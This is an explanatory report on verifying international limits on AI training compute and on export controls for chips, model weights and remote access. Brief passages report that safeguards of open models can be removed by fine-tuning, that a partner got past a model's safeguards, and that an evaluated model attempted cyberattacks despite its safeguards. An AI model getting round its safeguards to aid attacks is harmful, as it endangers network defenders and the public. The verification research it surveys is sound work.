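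Inspectors later choose some of the records at random. The operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the site, which check it against the hashes and rerun the calculation. If the operator said that an approved model produced an answer, that model should produce the same answer again. The inspectors receive only a result in an agreed form, such as whether the model was on the approved list.

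Random checks can work well even if they cover only a small share of jobs. If one job in a thousand is false and the computers re-run 5,000 jobs, they have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one false job. But the computers also have to recognise a false job as false, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware error, and Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating.

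Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The inspected state will fear that the taps are spying devices, and the inspecting state will fear that someone has rigged the computers that re-run the work. Scher and Thiergart call shared, trusted computers "a tall order". Cankaya proposes that each side use its own simple processors to compute the hashes and compare the results, while guards watch the equipment. A related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, splits the light in optical cables so that both sides receive the same signal. A demonstration device might need only a small team of engineers for a few months.

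Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined has worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic to demonstrate how two parties can inspect the code for such a check in advance. Code has an advantage over human inspectors because programmers can write it to keep only the agreed result.

### What could an operator do with the missing 5 per cent?

Re-running can test only work that left a record. To look for other work, inspectors can add up chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. The operator lists every job, inspectors verify as much of the list as they can, and they then calculate whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Avellar and Grunewald give the usual formula for the amount of computation:

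computation = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It could reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

If inspectors have accounted for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the missing 5 per cent could provide 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 580 days. The table repeats the calculation for lower limits and more complete accounting.

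| Chip-hours accounted for | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 580 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| 99% | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 99.9% | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Accounting for 95 per cent of a cluster's hours looks adequate if the limit is 10²⁶ operations, because inspectors would have more than a year and a half to notice something wrong, but it is close to useless if the limit is 10²⁴. The calculation also assumes that the cheat has only one cluster. Ten such clusters training a model together could reach 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, even with 95 per cent of each cluster's hours accounted for.

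Operators could also cheat by reporting false utilisation figures. If declared jobs ran at 40 per cent utilisation but the operator reported 35, one-eighth of the chip-hours would be free for other work, although the log would look full. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run, and Baker and colleagues also list estimating this as an open research problem.

### Measuring the current

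Sensors outside the chip could reveal some of this hidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything that looked different.

On that chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

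The alternative is to teach a model to recognise training. Kimpson describes two tests of this approach from earlier in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and the other by Rahman and Tajdari. The models in both tests were at least 97 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but their detection rates fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent against some disguises they had not been trained on. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, a second check raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

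Two problems make Kimpson's result less reassuring for a real data centre. The first is false alarms. If 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, which a large training run would cause. But they would probably need a much lower false alarm rate to investigate individual chips.

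Inspectors also have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, so an operator who cheats during that first visit could make later readings unreliable. When Kimpson mixed 18 short periods of training into the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Kimpson also used a very small AI model and did not test the monitor against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade it.

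### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by capping how fast groups of chips can send data to each other. Machines that train a model together have to exchange updates, while machines that answer users' questions (inference) can mostly work alone. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each group of chips would send about 10¹¹ bytes a second in training but only 10⁶ in inference. A cap between those figures would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model across many groups.

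A test of the idea used two machines with two older Nvidia chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation sent up to 700 kilobytes a second. The proposed limit was therefore 1 megabyte a second.

The next test used a distributed training method called DiLoCo, in which the machines exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the limit. A strict cap would stop the bursts but might not stop the training. At 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours to send, and an operator could wait that long for a run this small, though larger models would have to send far more.

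The prototype is easy to cheat because its traffic-measuring software ran on the operator's own machines. A treaty would need separate hardware that inspectors could examine. The limits may also be a poor fit for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces answers and learns from how well they score, because much of that work looks like inference.

### Checks inside the chip

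The chip could in principle provide the most accurate record of its use. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's low-level software. A stronger design would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that reveals tampering, to check every instruction and data transfer.

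Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, coverage would therefore become wide between about 2032 and 2034.

Rival governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. China might suspect that a counter in an American chip was a spying device, and the United States would worry about the same thing in a Chinese chip. According to Cankaya, no one has yet solved the problem of proving that an advanced chip contains no hidden functions. This is a main reason for preferring taps outside the chip.

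### Asking the people who would know

A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest methods to set up, and both have precedents. In Iraq, one official's defection led the government to hand over papers that inspectors had failed to find in four years.

If 200 people knew of a secret run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the chances are not independent, because a government could reduce all of them at once by threatening employees' families, and a company could tell most of its staff only a small part of what the run involves. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of these methods unclear. They also want reports to stay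 private and narrow, so that a programme meant to expose treaty violations is not used to collect trade secrets.

### How ready are these methods?

Published judgements about feasibility look more contradictory than they are.

| Study | What could work now | What needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Inspectors with physical access, who can often substitute for missing technology | Most of the technical methods, which need years of research |
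| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, to an uncertain degree | Checks on or beside the chip, which a cheat could probably evade today |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | No verification of rules on data-centre computing | The same rules, after five years of serious effort |
| Ansari (2026) | Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring | On-chip counters and proofs of training, which treaties need most |
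| Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) | Control of known data centres and new chips | Detection of small hidden clusters |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that spies and soldiers will use the computers under inspection and that a treaty must protect their secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so they can count on governments to admit inspectors. The disagreement about what is possible today therefore seems to be largely about how much access governments would tolerate.

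Harack and colleagues published the five-year estimate in July 2025. It holds only if states make the effort to build monitoring hardware inside data centres and at least one data centre that both sides have checked and can use to re-run work.

Some of that work has begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing several methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and will publish the failures as well as the successes. Both companies have an interest in promoting the field, but Lucid's test could expose serious weaknesses. Amodo also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing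 AI development.

Faster research might not be enough if AI and the chip industry keep changing. AMC Insights (2026) argues for a new inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, but notes that chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the procedures for inspecting AI would need continual revision. Ansari is also concerned that chip-making may spread to more companies and countries before the on-chip methods are ready.

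### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for using these methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

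The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models of a size that companies were already training in 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which helps explain why the chip limit is so low.

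Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and challenge inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips and would check whether each site was running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features in the chips could later replace some of the inspectors. Where the treaty allowed medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods.

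One objection is that verification could expose secrets. Permanent foreign access to every large data centre would be far more intrusive than IAEA visits to a reactor, because banks, hospitals and armies may all use the same computers. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this access would detect much more cheating but also reveal much more of military value. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Governments that think extinction less likely may disagree.

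Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years 3.7 × 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and 16 H100s could perform them in about 67 days. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too.

That restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips, because a new research idea leaves no stock to count. The proposal would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Critics may also fear that a government could use such powers to watch scientists for other reasons. The proposal acknowledges this danger but argues that superintelligence controlled by one company or state would concentrate power far more.

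The draft also leaves the chips in place, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Destroying the chips would give other countries years of warning, but it would end the ordinary uses of AI that the draft is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues hope that the threat of sanctions, and of stronger action if necessary, would deter this. They say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

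### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have not come close to terms like these. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

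An incident channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But each side decides what to tell the other, and the channel gives neither a way to check what it is told. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within a week of the summit, President Trump had rejected calls for closer cooperation with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

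Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. Inspectors could not verify a limit on superintelligence until the two sides had defined the term.

The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work.

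None of these commitments, as reported, gives either country a right to count the other's chips, enter its data centres or monitor its chip factories. The military commitment would be especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of serious effort. An inspector who examined a drone might find a button for human approval, but could not tell whether anyone would have to press it in a war.

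## Can borders be used to control software, model weights and remote access?

An inspector who counts 100,000 chips on Monday and 99,990 on Friday knows that ten are missing. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspection after the theft would find nothing missing, or zero "material unaccounted for" in nuclear inspectors' terms.

A copy of software or model weights can leave the country over a network, leaving officials no cargo to inspect. They can still monitor the companies that handle the information and the equipment needed to use it.

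### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States once classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which an eavesdropper can search for by trying every possible key. For much of the 1990s, the only encryption products American companies could easily export were those with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allow about a trillion possibilities. The products they sold at home could use 128-bit keys, which allow about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

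The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years but dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then, his supporters had published the program's source code (the instructions as a programmer writes them) on paper to get around the export rules, which did not restrict printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and turned it back into working software.

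The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 so did two of the three judges on an appeals panel. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to hear the case again, but the government changed the licensing rules before the rehearing.

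In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign buyers after a technical review. Programmers could also post source code publicly if they notified the government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the export controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software.

That verdict is a little too harsh if the aim was to delay the spread of strong encryption. For several years, many foreign users of American web browsers had only 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one. Some companies also sold the weak version at home to avoid maintaining two products. Intelligence agencies presumably benefited, but how much is not public. The delay also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened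 keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The controls worked best on companies with products to sell and licences to lose, and worst on individuals who gave their work away. Woodward and Rogoyski think published AI models raise the same problem. But unpublished models are harder to spread. A good programmer could recreate an encryption program from a description in a journal, but nobody can recreate a large model's weights that way. Printing 2.8 trillion weights at 5,000 a page would take 560 million pages.

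### When nothing is shipped

American export law has long covered more than physical shipments. Emailing controlled technical information to another country is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If a laboratory in California would need a licence to send a design to China, it also needs one to let a Chinese engineer on its staff read the design if the engineer is on a temporary visa. The rule does not cover permanent residents.

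Most evidence of compliance is therefore inside the company, in personnel files and records of who opened which document. The American government can demand these records without asking another state. But a record that someone opened a file does not show what they later told a friend. The rule is also expensive for universities with many foreign students. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that these universities might need licences for AI chips, models and cloud services if Congress extended the controls too broadly.

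Cloud computing made it harder to say when an export happens, since a company's files may be on servers in several countries. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains how BIS dealt with this in 2016. Storing unclassified technology or source code abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data end to end to federal standards and does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. An export takes place only when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the data, such as a password.

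If BIS treated weights as technology under this rule, a company could lawfully keep an encrypted copy in Germany for years. The export would be the transfer of a password a few dozen characters long, and an official watching only for large files crossing the border would miss it.

### A licence for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule included the first export control on model weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* dates the rule's release to 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The control covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these models' weights to a broad set of countries.

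Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send model weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applied to some weights that developers produced abroad with chips made using American technology. It exempted models whose weights were already widely available.

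Checking whether a model met the threshold would have been difficult. Officials could not have told from a file's size how much computation went into training the model, because a developer can train a model of the same size on twice as much data. They would have needed the developer's training records or the kind of data-centre monitoring that researchers are still testing. Only the developer could have told them who held copies, which they would also have needed to know.

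Officials never had to do this, because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations had taken effect. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* reports that BIS promised a replacement. The control's short life is therefore weak evidence about whether a licence for weights could work.

### The data centre's outgoing link

Large models have one property that makes them easier to contain than encryption programs, which is their size. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Engineers often store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, so a file of this size would be:

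2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The time needed to send it depends on the connection. The table also gives figures for a more precise 16-bit version, which is four times as large.

| Speed of the link | 4-bit version (1.4 terabytes) | 16-bit version (5.6 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3 hours | 12 hours |
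| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days | 17 months |

Such a file would be hard to detect at a national border. If a country's international cables carried 100 terabits a second, the 4-bit version would equal about a tenth of one second's traffic. It would probably be encrypted, and the sender could split it among thousands of connections.

A data centre has far fewer connections, and its owner can limit them. If a research site could send out only 1 megabit a second, a thief would need its entire capacity for more than four months to copy the weights, and someone would probably notice. The link would then resemble the gate at Votkinsk, where monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile.

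Such a limit works better for a site that trains models than for one that serves the public. At about six bytes a word, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for 1,000 people who each receive 20 words a second. A service with a million such users needs about 1 gigabit a second. A thief using 1 per cent of that link could remove the weights in 13 days, so the operator would need to compare outgoing traffic with the answers the model had produced.

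The limit also doesn't stop people from carrying weights out on portable drives. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket, so guards would have to search people as well as watch the network. The limit doesn't stop distillation either. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, which leave as ordinary traffic.

A company or its own government could set up this kind of checkpoint fairly quickly. A foreign government that wanted to rely on it would need access to the site, which would amount to a domestic inspection.

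### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control the use of a model instead of the movement of its weights. Anthropic had released two closely related models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra restrictions on subjects such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 was only for trusted partners (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

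Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to do the same for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

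The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

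On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It gave no such exemption for Fable 5. The administration lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

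The episode suggests that officials can enforce a border-style control on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement relies on goods with serial numbers. That is a good objection to controls on downloadable software, but Anthropic and its cloud partners were a chokepoint, and one letter stopped access worldwide within hours.

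The shutdown was easy to verify largely because it was complete, like the INF Treaty's limit of zero missiles. Anyone could check it by trying to use the models. A ban on foreigners alone would have been much harder to verify. An internet address roughly shows where a user is, unless the user disguises it, but it doesn't show their citizenship. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from a very large number of people. If 100 million foreigners tried to use the models and the document check wrongly accepted one in a thousand, 100,000 of them would still have access.

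The shutdown also did harm abroad. CEPA, a Washington research institute, says the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend computer networks, while Chinese competitors gained ground. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can send such letters without publishing a rule or asking for public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require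 licences where there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The government's case is strongest for model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But Fable's users never receive the weights; they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

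The government needs a broader argument to reach ordinary users. It could argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, which the regulations define partly as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. It could also argue that giving users access amounts to releasing the model, because distillation lets them extract much of its ability through its answers.

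Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. The letter named the models but no particular kinds of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that answers might help someone build. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, an answer is probably not a release just because it could be used for distillation.

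This is consistent with BIS's own advice in 2014 that people who use software in the cloud without downloading it are not receiving an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

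These arguments seem to give the critics the better case on ordinary access, though courts often defer to the government on national security. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the administration lifted the restrictions a week later.

The government also has a less formal way to check new models. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer doubts that the reviews are voluntary, because they are backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The reviews examine a model's capabilities before anyone abroad has used it, and checking a shipment could not reveal those capabilities.

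### Renting chips from abroad

Foreign companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in someone else's data centre. A Chinese developer that cannot legally buy 1,000 advanced chips might rent them in Malaysia, upload its training data and download the trained weights.

American law has largely allowed this. In 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter of what its customers create with it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explained in July that the rules still did not generally stop data centres from renting chips to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would require a licence. The November 2026 chip rule now covers some large rentals by attaching conditions to the chips.

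The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Negligence would be enough for a violation. BIS would decide which items, countries and uses to control.

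The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A Senate version, introduced in December 2025, has sponsors from both parties. One sponsor argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill but criticizes the Senate's definition of cloud services as too narrow.

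The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July. A month earlier, Representative Mike Lawler had proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through an amendment titled *Remote Access Security Act* (Lawler, 2026). By 8 December, the defence bill included three chip bills, but not this one.

If the act becomes law, cloud providers will do most of the checking. They can ask for a customer's identity documents, find out who owns the company and record where its staff log in. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office.

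A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* quotes one sponsor, John Moolenaar, as saying it would require providers to verify their users' identities. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a weaker change in the law, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily. Voluntary reports could give investigators leads, but a provider could stay silent to keep a large customer.

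Identity checks have the same weakness as the end-user statements that importers sign. A front company in Singapore can supply genuine documents, and its owners can hide their connection to the real user. But unlike a company that ships goods, a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can stop the service as soon as it becomes suspicious.

These advantages matter most for large training runs. Based on the earlier figures for an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so a provider would have good reason to ask who was paying. If the customer split the work among 50 front companies, each would need only about 640 chips for three months. Individual providers might not find that unusual, so someone would have to compare their records to detect the run.

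### What can anyone check after publication?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, a limit on who may possess the model is practically impossible to verify. Border officials have nothing to examine, and inspectors would have to search every computer and portable drive in a country to show that there was no copy there.

Officials could easily see whether a company had broken a ban on publishing model weights, but they could not undo the publication. They could ask websites to remove the file, but they would not know how many people already had it. This is a sensible reason for the 2025 rule's exemption of widely available weights.

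Some uses of a published model remain visible. A company that offers the model to the public has to advertise the service, so inspectors can find it, send it questions and check whether the answers match the published model's. Governments can require their suppliers to declare which models they use, and then audit the contracts.

Running a very large model also takes hardware. The 1.4-terabyte file would fill almost all the memory of ten H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, leaving little for running the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Those have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, slightly too little for the 4-bit version. An owner could still run it slowly by keeping part of the file in ordinary memory, or compress it further and lose some quality. But serving millions of people would take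 thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding those.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free programs let people run small, compressed models on consumer computers, where cloud providers cannot monitor them. The model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025. Users can also modify the models they download, and Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

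Gomes nevertheless argues for open release, mainly because most countries cannot train advanced models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI needs. Without published weights, the rest would have to send their data to foreign companies and accept whatever terms those companies or their governments set. The June shutdown strengthens this argument, because no government could have switched off a model that a hospital in Brazil was running on its own computers. Publication also lets outside researchers study a model directly, and inspectors could re-run work done with it without protecting secret weights.

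Gomes adds that restrictions may push people towards smuggled chips, unapproved services and providers outside Western rules, where nobody monitors them. The supporting evidence includes a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Such evidence makes evasion plausible, but it does not show that restrictions increase total harm.

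The risks of publication have also become easier to measure. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On a simulated company network, the model completed an entire attack in one attempt out of ten, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 recent browser flaws, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

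On this evidence, published models currently give attackers a useful but second-rate tool. To prevent the release of a much more dangerous model, a government would have to examine it while the developer still had the only copies. The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, but people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it for as long as they had the chips to run it.

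## Can conditions on trade secure inspection inside a country?

A foreign government that wants to test an unpublished model, or count the chips in a data centre, usually needs the host government's permission. Suppliers of a scarce good can try to get that permission by selling only to countries that accept inspection.

Inspectors then do the difficult part, which is judging what happens inside the buyer's factories. Border officials only have to recognise the goods and look up whether the destination has accepted inspection, and they need nobody's consent to do that. A simple model shows when a buyer has reason to accept:

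A × (1 − r) > I

A is what the goods are worth each year to the government buying them, r is the share of that value it could get elsewhere, and I is the yearly cost of inspection, including lost secrets. Suppose the goods are worth $10 billion a year and the government would pay up to $3 billion a year to keep inspectors out. It should accept inspection as long as it can replace less than 70 per cent of the goods' value from other suppliers, smugglers or its own factories.

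Offering trade in exchange for inspection works best for goods that buyers need repeatedly. A country that imports reactor fuel has to keep meeting its supplier's conditions to get more, but one that has already imported a machine can expel the inspectors and keep the machine.

### The nuclear suppliers' rule

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978. Members would export listed nuclear goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if the goods, or the plant using them, came under IAEA safeguards. This condition did not cover any plant the buyer had built itself.

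The suppliers closed this gap in April 1992. The policy in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) requires the buyer to have a safeguards agreement in force that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A licensing officer can check this in minutes, because the IAEA publishes a list of its agreements.

The policy had two exceptions, for existing contracts and for supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants under safeguards. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2021) describes how suppliers used them to supply India and Pakistan, neither of which had safeguards on all its plants. Russia cited safety when it sold fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. China, which joined the group in 2004, reportedly said that its supply of two reactors to Pakistan fell under an earlier agreement, and in 2010 it said the same about two more.

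India obtained a broader exception in September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had promised, including separating its civil plants from its military ones, adopting an Additional Protocol for the civil plants and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, suppliers could sell to India for use in safeguarded civil plants. India kept its weapons and decided which plants counted as civil.

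According to the Congressional Research Service, India's plan would put eight more power reactors under inspection, for a total of 14 out of a possible 22. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) notes that a significant part of the nuclear complex would stay outside inspection and could have a military role. According to the Belfer Center, India can choose whether to submit each new plant to safeguards, and India had kept its prototype fast breeder reactor, which can produce plutonium, outside them.

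Imports for inspected reactors can also free domestic uranium for plants that nobody inspects. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and burns 350 in its power reactors. If it imports 200 tonnes for the inspected reactors, it can use 250 tonnes of its own uranium elsewhere instead of 50, and the inspectors' records will still be accurate.

Sixteen years of restricted supply did not make India accept full safeguards, but India opened more reactors to inspection in return for renewed access. It is hard to say how many other countries the 1992 rule persuaded, because most buyers had already accepted full safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

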